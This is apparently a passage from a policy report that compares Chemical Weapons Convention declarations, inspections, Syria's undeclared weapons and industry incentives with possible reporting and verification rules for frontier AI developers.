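A declaration can be deliberately false in two ways. A company may deceive its own government, which passes on the false figures in good faith. Or the government may deceive other states, either by misreporting its own work or by colluding with a company.

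### Which deception routine inspections can catch

Suppose the owner of the thiodiglycol plant makes 18 tonnes, declares 12 and secretly sells the other 6. Its government does not know about the sale but would want to. Routine inspection suits this case well. Officials can compel the company to hand over its purchase records, inspectors can check whether it bought enough raw material for 18 tonnes, and the government's escorts want the inspectors to succeed.

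If the defence ministry ordered the extra 6 tonnes, it could supply the raw material from state stocks, so the company's purchase records would match the declared 12 tonnes. The escorts would know what to hide from the inspectors and would attend every interview. The ministry could also avoid routine inspection by making the chemical at an undeclared site, because the OPCW chooses sites for these inspections from lists that governments provide.

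Routine inspections still make this second deception harder. The plant's managers and workers would all have to keep the secret, and raw material bought abroad might appear in another country's trade figures. But the inspections were not designed to deal with a dishonest government. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, distinguishes routine inspections, which confirm what a state has declared, from challenge inspections, which investigate a particular suspicion. Trapp, a chemist who spent 13 years at the Technical Secretariat, writes that chemical verification mostly resembles risk assessment and spot checks, not the strict accounting used for nuclear material.

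The lack of "uncertainties" in the 2024 industry inspections is therefore better evidence about companies than about governments.

### What Syria left out

Syria is a test of the second kind of deception. In August 2013, an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Western governments threatened air strikes, Russia and the United States negotiated an alternative, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that September. Syria then declared its chemical weapons, and a joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations removed the declared stockpile in about a year. The OPCW has since verified the destruction of all the chemicals shipped out of the country and all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

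By 2014, however, there were new reports of chemical attacks, and other governments doubted that Syria had declared everything. The OPCW's Director-General set up a Declaration Assessment Team to look for gaps. Syria amended its declaration 20 times in response to the team's work. According to the OPCW, the amendments added a production facility, four research and development facilities, six chemical warfare agents and a substantial number of munitions.

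The team raised 26 outstanding issues and had resolved seven of them by the end of 2024. Even wide access did not always give inspectors an answer. The Executive Council had ordered regular inspections of two sites belonging to a Syrian research centre, with access to every room. In November 2018, inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at one of them. Six years later, on their eleventh round of inspections, they still had no explanation sufficient to close the matter.

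In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, identify the facilities behind three attacks in March 2017, and resolve the outstanding issues, but Syria did none of this.

President Bashar al-Assad fled on 8 December 2024, and the new authorities let OPCW teams return in March 2025. The teams interviewed experts from the old program, and in January 2026 the authorities handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. In March 2026 the OPCW said that new information supported its earlier conclusion that the former government had withheld information about the program's extent.

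OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), published in May, reports that Syria had declared 26 locations related to chemical weapons, but that more than 100 others may have been involved. Samples from buried barrels contained two chemical warfare agents. In May, inspectors also found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta and quotes the UN's disarmament chief calling the findings a "momentous discovery". Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* adds that some of the bombs matched those used in attacks in March and April 2017, and that the Syrian authorities had arrested 18 suspects. In August, OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs, according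 to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014.

A cooperative government may not control all the evidence either. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW advised the new authorities to leave them in place, but had to postpone its visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said they had been removed in December and reportedly destroyed by a local scrapyard. The government opened an investigation into the army base.

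The Syrian case concerned a state weapons program, not private industry, so it cannot show how often governments falsify figures about companies. Syria had also joined the treaty under threat of attack, which gave it unusually strong reasons both to declare something and to hold something back.

The case shows that outsiders can find gaps in a government's account while that government is still in power. The 20 amendments and 26 issues came from comparing documents, interviewing officials and taking samples. But finding the gaps did not make the government fill them. Other states knew for a decade that the declaration was unreliable, and learned much of what it had left out only after the government fell. The number of resolved issues was still seven in May 2026, partly because the inspectors had so many new sites and documents to examine.

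### Asking for an explanation

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* gives a government that doubts another's account several ways to ask about it, with increasing pressure on the suspected government.

| What the doubting government can do | What follows |
|---|---|
| Ask the other government directly | It must answer within 10 days |
| Ask the Executive Council to obtain an answer | The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, and the other government has 10 days to answer |
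| Tell the Council that the answer is inadequate | The Council seeks a further answer and can call for a group of experts to examine the evidence |
| Request a special session of the Council | The Council can recommend measures |
| Request a special session of all States Parties, if the doubt remains after 60 days or seems urgent | The Conference can recommend measures |

These steps work well for clearing up misunderstandings. If a foreign government noticed that a known thiodiglycol plant was missing from a declaration, the answer might be that the plant had closed. The steps are weaker against a lie, because the suspected government writes the answer. But that government must still give a specific account, which later evidence can contradict.

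Governments have recently used the procedure over allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war. In March 2026, the Director-General told the Executive Council that the parties were holding a dialogue under Article IX. The OPCW had not received a sufficiently substantiated request to do more, and its staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

Governments can also avoid the Article IX procedure. After the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, Britain ran a criminal investigation and asked the OPCW to confirm which nerve agent the attackers had used. Trapp notes that Britain demanded answers from Russia in ways that did not follow that procedure. British officials alluded to an undeclared part of Russia's weapons program but never formally pursued the matter at the OPCW as non-compliance.

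### Challenge inspections

A government that is not satisfied with an answer, or does not want to wait for one, can request a challenge inspection of any facility or location in another State Party. The site does not have to be declared, so this is the treaty's main remedy when a government leaves a site out of its declaration.

The Director-General must notify the suspected government at least 12 hours before inspectors are due at its border or airport. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if a three-quarters majority, at least 31 of its 41 members, considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. The accuser and the accused cannot vote.

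The suspected government must let inspectors into the site to establish the relevant facts, although it can use managed access to protect unrelated secrets. The accuser may send an observer if the suspected government agrees. In their final report, the inspectors record any refusal of the observer and assess how well the government cooperated. The report goes to every State Party, so other governments would learn much more than they do from a routine inspection.

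No challenge inspection has ever taken place. The OPCW received no requests for one in 2024, although its staff train for them. *Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarises a workshop on the logistical, communications and political problems that one might cause. Experts were therefore already preparing for the first challenge inspection by 2002, five years after the treaty took effect.

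Challenge inspections may have gone unused because the threat of one deters cheating. This may be true of some countries, but nobody can count the programs that governments decided not to start. It does not fit Syria, which kept undeclared weapons for years while other governments openly doubted its declaration. Even the attack on Douma in April 2018 did not lead to a challenge inspection, although it killed about 43 people and injured more than 500, according to *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020).

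Trapp instead thinks governments were reluctant to be the first to use an untested procedure and feared the political risks. A badly conducted inspection might also have damaged the procedure itself. Finding nothing is also a risk. If Syria had moved its bombs before the inspectors arrived, it could have used their report to claim innocence.

Governments also had less confrontational options. The Declaration Assessment Team and a separate fact-finding mission both worked with Syria's consent, so nobody had to make a formal accusation. But Trapp points out that the States Parties had never negotiated terms of reference for either body, so the work depended on what Syria, and later Russia, would support. That left both bodies open to charges of bias and poor procedure.

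Andersson Sundén and colleagues blame states' reluctance to request challenge inspections on the protection that powerful allies give to suspected states. An accuser may also have to reveal intelligence, because its request must include the information behind its suspicion. And if the Executive Council decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider charging the accuser for part of the inspection's cost.

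Fear of losing the Council vote seems a weaker explanation. In 2013, when the Council approved the plan to destroy Syria's weapons, it gave States Parties the right to have the OPCW inspect any other site they identified as part of the Syrian program. The OPCW had to inspect the site as soon as possible unless the Director-General judged this unwarranted or the governments resolved the matter by talking, and the Council could not stop the inspection. No government used that right either, which suggests that the main difficulty was making the accusation and dealing with its consequences.

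### The President's power to refuse

The U.S. Code also lets the President deny any inspection in the United States, including a challenge inspection, that may threaten national security.

This is understandable because a challenge inspection can target any location, including a nuclear weapons laboratory or an intelligence agency, and a hostile government might invent a suspicion to look inside. But the treaty already addresses this danger by letting the host protect unrelated secrets and the Council reject abusive requests. It also states that each State Party "shall permit" a challenge inspection, with no exception for national security. Under general treaty law, a government cannot use its own laws to excuse breaking a treaty.

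The wording is broad, because the President need only decide that an inspection "may" pose a threat. Any other country could pass the same law, and the United States would then be badly placed to object if that country refused an inspection. A refusal would look much the same whether the site contained a secret aircraft or an illegal weapon. The exception therefore makes American declarations less reassuring even if no President ever uses it.

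### When a company's lead is also its government's

The comparison with AI in the rest of this section is this report's own, except where it names a source.

A government may depend on a frontier AI developer to stay ahead of a rival, which is rarely true of an ink maker covered by the Chemical Weapons Convention. In July 2025, the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A government could therefore be submitting declarations about its own military suppliers.

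Governments also have a broader interest in their companies' success. Baker and colleagues observed in 2025 that American and Chinese lawmakers appeared to be retreating from stricter AI rules, partly because neither country wanted to fall behind the other. They note that the United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries. A government that restricts exports to preserve a lead might understate what its companies' newest models can do, so that its rival does not speed up. It might also omit from its declarations a training run that broke an agreed limit.

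Companies and governments will not always want the same thing. A company that sells its models abroad could lose customers if they learned it had helped its government falsify a declaration. But a rival cannot see whether a company and its government are cooperating, and will probably assume that they are.

An invented example shows how little a declaration is worth in that situation. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a country is hiding a large training run. An honest government with nothing to hide would always declare that there was no such run. A government that was hiding one would say the same, perhaps 95 per cent of the time. After reading the declaration, the rival should still put the chance of a hidden run at about 29 per cent:

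(0.30 × 0.95) ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) = 0.29

Suppose the rival has an independent check that catches 90 per cent of hidden runs and never raises a false alarm. If the check found nothing, the chance of a hidden run would fall to about 4 per cent (0.03 ÷ 0.73). The rival would get most of its reassurance from the check and very little from the government's word.

A challenge inspection might be a poor way to check a government's declarations about its AI companies. Workers could not remove 100,000 chips from a data centre in 12 hours, but they could stop a training run, delete its records and copy the model to another site before the inspectors landed. Syria's buried barrels still contained traces of chemical agents years later, but a deleted training run may leave no comparable evidence unless inspectors have already arranged for tamper-resistant records.

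A national security exception would also matter more in AI. If a government could refuse inspections of any company that did military work, a few defence contracts could exempt most of its frontier developers from inspection.

### What could make a government's account believable

AI chip suppliers' sales records could provide one independent check on a government's declarations. If a government declared 100,000 chips at a site and the supplier's records showed 130,000, a rival would know to ask about the other 30,000. Few companies make advanced chips, so there would be few sets of records to compare. A government would also find it harder to falsify the figures if the chips' designer, manufacturer and buyer were in different countries.

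A rival may not trust the supplier either. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the main problems with security features built into chips, and sales records have the same weakness. A country that makes its own chips could pressure both the supplier and the buyer. Chips can also change hands after the first sale, and the records would not show what anyone did with them. Supplier records would therefore be most useful for countries that import their chips.

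Reciprocal visits would let each government send inspectors it trusts. Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention allows any two States Parties to arrange inspections between themselves. Under a similar rule for AI, the United States and China could inspect each other's data centres. Each government would have a reason to treat its visitors well, since its own inspectors would expect the same treatment.

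An obvious objection is that visitors would look for secrets to take home. Engineers skilled enough to recognise a disguised training run could also learn from a competitor's methods. The host government would still decide which sites to show, and it could end the visits in a crisis, as Russia did with New START inspections. The monitoring devices that Baker and colleagues propose would reduce how much of the company's work visitors see, but would not detect an undeclared data centre.

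A state might find it easier to admit international staff than a rival's officials. Trapp explains that the OPCW recruits from as many regions as possible and forbids its staff to take instructions from any government. Inspectors also need scientifically sound methods, so that others can accept their findings without relying on their personal judgement.

Governments may reject even an international body's findings. In 2017, a joint OPCW–UN investigation blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia and Iran sponsored a draft decision that effectively questioned the investigation's results and integrity. At the UN Security Council, Russia also vetoed extensions of the investigators' mandate. More recently, a senior Chinese diplomat complained of growing "politicization and division" at the OPCW, according to China Daily (2025).

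In 2026, inspectors found bombs that matched those used at Khan Shaykhun. This supports the investigators' conclusion, but it came nine years after the attack. Neutral staff can establish facts that most governments accept, but they cannot make a government accept a finding that harms its ally. An AI inspectorate would have another problem if many of the people qualified to work for it had built their careers at American or Chinese companies.

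Domestic penalties could make companies more careful about what they tell their governments. If executives faced prison for signing a false declaration, a foreign government would have more reason to believe the company had not invented its figures. Large fines could have a similar effect.

This would help against a company that deceives its government, but much less against a government that asks a company to lie, because that government would decide whether to prosecute. Other countries where the company does business could impose their own penalties, but they would need evidence from inside it. Baker and colleagues therefore consider how to protect whistleblowers from state suppression. They warn that the value of whistleblower programs depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A small team with security clearances might be better able to keep a violation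 secret than a large company.

Baker and colleagues also suggest that an agreement could define refusal to cooperate as a violation, so that other states would not have to prove what an inspection would have found. A President who blocked an inspection on national security grounds would still be breaking the agreement. This would discourage refusal only if other governments were willing to penalise a powerful country. A modest penalty might not be enough even against a much weaker one. The States Parties suspended some of Syria's rights in April 2021, but the Assad government still did not complete its declaration.

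## What brings private companies into such a system

The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, but it relies on data that belongs to companies. Most large chemical producers backed the treaty, although the industry had the money to mount serious opposition. They had helped write the rules, and they stood to lose trade if their own governments did not join.

### How chemical companies came to support the treaty

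In 1984 the United States proposed a draft treaty with intrusive inspections. The chemical industry took part in the negotiations from 1986, according to *Genesis and Historical Development*, an account by India's National Authority (NACWC). By then companies could expect some kind of treaty to apply to their plants. Taking part gave them a say in what they would have to report and what inspectors could see.

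Few diplomats knew how a chemical plant worked, so they needed help. According to IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, Pugwash, an international network of scientists, gave negotiators and outside experts an informal place to discuss subjects that were not yet ready for formal talks. A 1991 study by Pugwash and SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, used thiodiglycol as its test case and cleared up many technical questions about inspecting industry.

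At a conference with 70 governments in Canberra in September 1989, representatives of 95 per cent of the world's chemical producers publicly pledged to help achieve a global ban on chemical weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. The major producers had previously disagreed about inspections, mainly because of the risk to their secrets. The last obstacle was persuading delegates from developing countries, who feared that a ban would hold back their economies. Iran and Iraq joined the pledge, although both faced accusations of using chemical weapons in their recent war. Libya and Syria boycotted the conference.

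Chemical companies also had a reputation to repair. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The same year, the makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide American forces had sprayed in Vietnam, settled a lawsuit by veterans who blamed it for their illnesses. Few companies wanted the public to associate them with poison gas as well. In 1990 a subsidiary of Occidental Petroleum refused to sell the US Army an ingredient for nerve agents.

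The final treaty required little of most firms. Frederick Webber, president of the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), the main American trade body, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in April 1997 that only about 200 American facilities would face both reporting and inspection. CMA members had tested the declaration forms and inspection procedures before endorsing them. Companies could support the ban because hardly any of them made chemical weapons and they had already measured the burden of compliance.

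### The penalty for staying outside

The treaty also gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join. Since 29 April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, members have been allowed to trade Schedule 2 chemicals only with other members, under a rule reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site in paragraph 31 of the Schedule 2 section. During those first three years, a buyer in a non-member country needed a certificate from its government stating what the chemical was for, who would use it, and that nobody would resell it abroad.

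If the United States had stayed out of the Convention, a German ink maker could no longer have bought thiodiglycol from an American plant. The American producer would have lost the sale because of the Senate's decision, and would have had good reason to complain to its senators.

The CMA's members accounted for more than 90 per cent of American capacity for basic chemicals, and the association estimated that $600 million in annual sales was at risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists page *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. That was about 1 per cent of the industry's exports, which Webber put at more than $60 billion. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, also warned of losses of hundreds of millions of dollars and said that the country would be joining the "pariah nations" the treaty was meant to isolate.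 Senator Joseph Biden reminded the committee that the United States had itself insisted on these sanctions during the negotiations.

Fear of lost sales can't fully explain the industry's support, since the Canberra pledge came more than three years before governments signed the treaty. But that fear gave companies a reason to push for ratification by a particular date. The penalty also applies automatically, without a vote for sanctions or the accusation by another government that a challenge inspection requires.

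### What American opponents said in 1997

The hearing at which Webber spoke was mostly a platform for the treaty's critics. The committee's chairman, Senator Jesse Helms, said that the treaty would affect at least 3,000 businesses and perhaps 8,000, and that the CMA represented only 191. Biden put the number affected at about 2,000 and said that 90 per cent of them would only have to fill in a short form.

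Helms also quoted Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, who had told the committee that big companies got along well with big government. Rumsfeld argued that their skill at dealing with bureaucracies kept smaller competitors out. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested that companies hoped to sell more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber told the senators that he was "outraged" by such suggestions and pointed to the industry's record of supporting strict export controls.

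Kevin Kearns, who represented about 1,000 mostly family-owned firms, objected that an inspection could cost a company between $10,000 and $500,000, that inspections without a warrant would violate the Constitution, and that hostile countries would put spies on the inspection teams. He said the forms might take only two and a half hours to fill out, but a firm could spend hundreds of hours finding out whether it used any of the chemicals.

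Wayne Spears, who owned a company that made plastic pipe fittings, said he would put off an expansion employing at least 200 more people until he knew what the treaty required. To protect his methods, he did not let even the suppliers of his machines into his plants. According to Biden, Spears had little to fear, because the rules exempted plastics makers and did not cover firms that merely used a solvent such as acetone. His testimony is better evidence of how little some companies knew about the treaty than of how much it would burden them. Opponents had also claimed the support of a large federation of small businesses, but according to FAS's *Business backs the CWC*, one of the federation's vice-presidents called this "100% incorrect" and said its members would not be affected.

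Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas firm with about 200 employees, supported the treaty's aims but feared that a visitor could learn his company's methods just by seeing how it arranged its equipment and what temperatures it used. A Commerce Department official replied that the government would go through the plant with the company before an inspection and negotiate an agreement to keep inspectors away from what was sensitive.

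Some opponents preferred a domestic law. A bill by Senator Jon Kyl would have made it a crime for Americans to make or use chemical weapons, without admitting foreign inspectors. It would have dealt with criminals at home, but other governments would have learned nothing about American industry from it. Most AI laws today also give other governments no information about the industry they regulate.

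The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, with Republicans split 29 to 26 in favour. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) reports that the White House paid serious attention only because the treaty would take effect on 29 April with or without the United States. The same deadline helped the Republican leadership extract 28 conditions. Krepon thought the worst condition was the ban on sending samples abroad, because China, Russia and Iran would probably copy it.

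### Almost three years without American industry declarations

FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's 1997 advisory to its clients, warned that reporting deadlines would probably slip until Congress passed a law and officials wrote the regulations.

The American government owed its first declaration under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of May 1997, but the Bureau of Export Administration did not publish the rules for companies until 30 December 1999. Companies then had until March 2000 to file, 34 months after the treaty's deadline. The delay occurred even though the main chemical industry trade association wanted the treaty and the government had proposed much of it.

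A similar delay would do more harm in AI. If the computing needed for a given capability halves every eight months, one of the lower estimates, it falls about 19-fold in 34 months. Governments could avoid much of the delay by passing domestic laws first and letting the treaty take effect only for states that have them.

### Penalties and gaps in national law

A government also has to decide what happens to a company that ignores the law. Tanzman and Kellman write that without a penalty, a duty to report is "merely hortatory" and too few companies will comply. They found that governments had made very different choices by 2000.

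| Country | Maximum penalty for failing to report, as of 2000 |
|---|---|
| Australia | One year in prison |
| Canada | Five years in prison or a fine of 500,000 Canadian dollars |
| Germany | Administrative fine of 100,000 marks |
| New Zealand | One year in prison or a fine of 100,000 New Zealand dollars |
| South Korea | Two years in prison or a fine of 10 million won |
| Switzerland | Prison or a fine of 1 million francs; six months or 100,000 francs for negligence |

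Australia, Britain and New Zealand punished only companies that withheld information deliberately or recklessly, while Germany and Switzerland also punished carelessness. In Britain, a director could be guilty along with the company if the offence resulted from the director's neglect. The United States government can also take away the export privileges of anyone who breaks its criminal ban on chemical weapons.

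Many countries still have incomplete laws for implementing the Convention. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts how many of the 193 States Parties had reported each kind of legislation by 31 July 2025.

| What national law covers | In full, 2013 | In full, 2025 | In part, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic measures that every member needs | 107 | 130 | 36 |
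| First declarations of industrial facilities | 177 | 159 | 8 |
| Yearly reports on Schedule 2 chemicals | 95 | 118 | 13 |
| Yearly reports on Schedule 3 chemicals | 95 | 119 | 11 |
| Declarations of other chemical production facilities | 96 | 118 | 15 |
| Inspectors' access to plants | 95 | 118 | 12 |
| Protection of confidential information | 94 | 127 | 9 |

About 61 per cent of members therefore have full legislation for declaring OCPFs, 28 years after the treaty took effect. The gap is less serious because fewer than half of the members have declared any industrial facilities. But some countries with declarable plants have not yet reported any law covering them to the OPCW. Kuwait, for example, had reported only partial legislation for its yearly declarations, according to the OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023).

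These figures come from governments themselves and are not very reliable. The number of countries reporting full legislation for first declarations fell from 177 to 159, although countries rarely repeal such laws. The OPCW attributes such discrepancies partly to poor record-keeping by national governments. Of the 27 countries that have reported no legislation, only nine answered the OPCW's latest request for information.

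National law also delays changes to the treaty. The new Schedule 1 entries for Novichok nerve agents bound every member from June 2020. Five years later, only 82 countries had told the OPCW that the change had taken effect in their own law. Another 12 were working on it, and the other 99 either had not acted or had not reported doing so. Some countries copy the chemical lists into their statutes and have to amend those statutes whenever the lists change, while others refer directly to the treaty's list. An AI agreement that revised its computing threshold every year would need national laws that refer directly to the agreement's threshold.

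### What governments can already demand of AI companies

Several governments can compel AI developers to report, and an AI treaty could build on these powers. The table lists four sets of rules that are in place or due to start by January 2027, and one that the United States withdrew.

| Rules | What companies report | To whom | Threshold | Can the recipient pass it abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
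| EU AI Act | Models above the threshold; serious incidents; technical documents on request | The European Commission's AI Office | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Yes, to foreign regulators under a confidentiality arrangement |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | State Office of Emergency Services | 10^26 FLOP; some duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | The law names only state and federal recipients |
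| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents | An office in the state's financial regulator | Close to California's | No express permission |
| China's filing rules | Type and purpose of the algorithm; a self-assessment; a security assessment | Cyberspace Administration of China | No computing threshold; public services able to influence opinion | No express permission; officials must protect trade secrets |
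| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | Training plans; security of model weights; safety test results; large computing clusters | Commerce Department | 10^26 operations, or a cluster capable of 10^20 a second | Only if the President put disclosure ahead of confidentiality |

The notification required by the EU AI Act comes closest to a chemical declaration. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The Act applies to any company that offers its model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market.

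A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office their risk management framework and a report on each new model before they release it. They also report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. The Act exempts AI built exclusively for military purposes, and a model that a company uses only for its own research may also fall outside it.

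California's law covers more of what companies do internally. The largest developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, which could include using AI for AI research. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York will allow 72 hours. California's penalties are a much weaker deterrent for a large company than the EU Act's. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation, while a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million under the EU Act.

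China's rules, by contrast, apply to services open to the Chinese public and mainly regulate the content those services produce, so a developer can train a very capable model for internal use without filing anything under them. Officials who inspect a service can require the company to explain the source and scale of its training data. A separate data security law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without the government's approval.

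The American federal rule required the information most relevant to other states but lasted the shortest time. President Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make developers report training runs at the planning stage. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also collects chemical declarations, proposed quarterly reporting. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalised the proposal. The bureau's chemical rules rest on an Act of Congress and a treaty, which a new president cannot cancel on taking office.

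### Reports that stop at the border

A chemical company's report to its government is the first half of a journey, and none of the AI laws requires the second.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act permits the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries, where necessary, if the two sides have agreed on how to protect it. An international inspectorate like the OPCW is not a national regulator, so sharing with one might need a separate legal basis. Sharing with a rival government would also require a confidentiality arrangement that the EU considered adequate, and the EU is least likely to accept one with the governments that most need reassurance.

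California's law lets officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but they must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and national security. The federal government could in principle pass a report to an international body. California could not file a declaration with one on the country's behalf, because the US Constitution bars individual states from making treaties. The federal government would need to collect the information itself or get it from the states.

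Companies can already report to an international body without going through a government. Since 2025, the OECD has published AI developers' answers to a questionnaire on how they manage AI risks. Answering is voluntary and the answers are public, so they contain little that a company would want to keep from competitors.

To share company data with other states, governments would need a clause like those in the laws that implement the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires a named office to compile company reports and send specified parts to a specified body. The clause could be short, but it would be much harder to pass than the reporting duties themselves, because legislators would be voting to give foreign governments information about companies they regard as national assets.

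### The proposals of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 signed by more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, urged the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. An agreement to pace development would need a way to check what companies in other countries were doing. Unlike the manufacturers in Canberra, however, the signatories are employees and cannot commit their companies.

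Their employers have also moved. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei set out what a law for frontier developers should contain:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing;
- evaluators working inside the companies;
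- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves from competitors. Rumsfeld made a similar complaint about the chemical treaty. The complaint has some merit, since a large developer can afford evaluators and lawyers that a start-up cannot. Lawmakers can limit the problem with thresholds, which the chemical treaty bases on tonnage and California bases on revenue. But thresholds do not remove the suspicion that the largest companies want a delay because they are ahead.

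A government with the powers Amodei describes would know far more about its developers than any government does now, and it could fill in most of an AI declaration from its own files. Other countries would learn what those files contain only if that government agreed to share them.

Britain's proposal deals most directly with relations between states. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, so a disclosure rule agreed there would reach the governments of nearly all the leading developers.

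Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026). The Chemical Weapons Convention also came before most of the laws that implemented it, but it required its members to pass them, and many were still late. If the compact contains only principles, a government could sign it without gaining any power to make a company disclose an incident.

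### Whether AI has an equivalent of the trade penalty

The comparison here is this report's own. The Chemical Weapons Convention's penalty worked on companies that wanted to sell abroad, so the obvious equivalent for AI companies is losing access to markets. The EU already uses this pressure, since an American developer that wants European customers has to report to the AI Office whether or not the US government approves.

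This gives the EU information about foreign companies without their governments' help, but companies can respond by staying out of the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld some new models from Europe, citing uncertainty about the rules there. Chinese developers that publish their model weights can reach users abroad without selling them anything. Market access is weakest as an incentive between the United States and China, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China and would lose few customers if Beijing shut them out.

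An AI treaty could copy paragraph 31 and forbid members to sell advanced AI chips, or the machines that make them, to countries outside it. For a developer that imports its chips, this would be far worse than the loss of 1 per cent of exports that American chemical companies faced. Even the United States would be exposed if it stayed outside, since its chip designers depend on factories in Taiwan, which depend on machines from the Netherlands.

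The size of the penalty makes the threat to impose it less credible. Chemical exporters lost little by giving up some sales of thiodiglycol, so other governments could credibly promise to restrict those sales. To penalize the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan would have to cut off a major customer that also helps to protect them. China has lived with American chip restrictions for several years and is building up its own production, so it has less to lose from staying out. It might reasonably ask for access to chips in return for joining, which would require the United States to give up a restriction that it regards as part of its lead.

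Taiwan also poses a legal difficulty, because most countries do not recognise it as a state and it is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. An AI treaty that copied the Convention's trade rule word for word would forbid its members to buy from the place that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Negotiators would have to write an exception or let Taiwan take part without joining as a state.

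Timing may be the biggest obstacle. The chemical trade ban took effect 16 years after the American draft of 1984. If an AI treaty were drafted in 2027 and took as long, it would start to restrict chip sales in 2043. Governments could have lost their leverage over the chip supply by then, according to Ansari's estimate.

Exporting governments could act sooner by using the licences they already require for many chip sales. They could approve large shipments only to countries that declare their big data centres and accept visits to them. This would need no new treaty, and it would bring in countries that want to import more of their chips. But it would put much less pressure on the United States, which issues many of those licences and is home to most of the leading developers.
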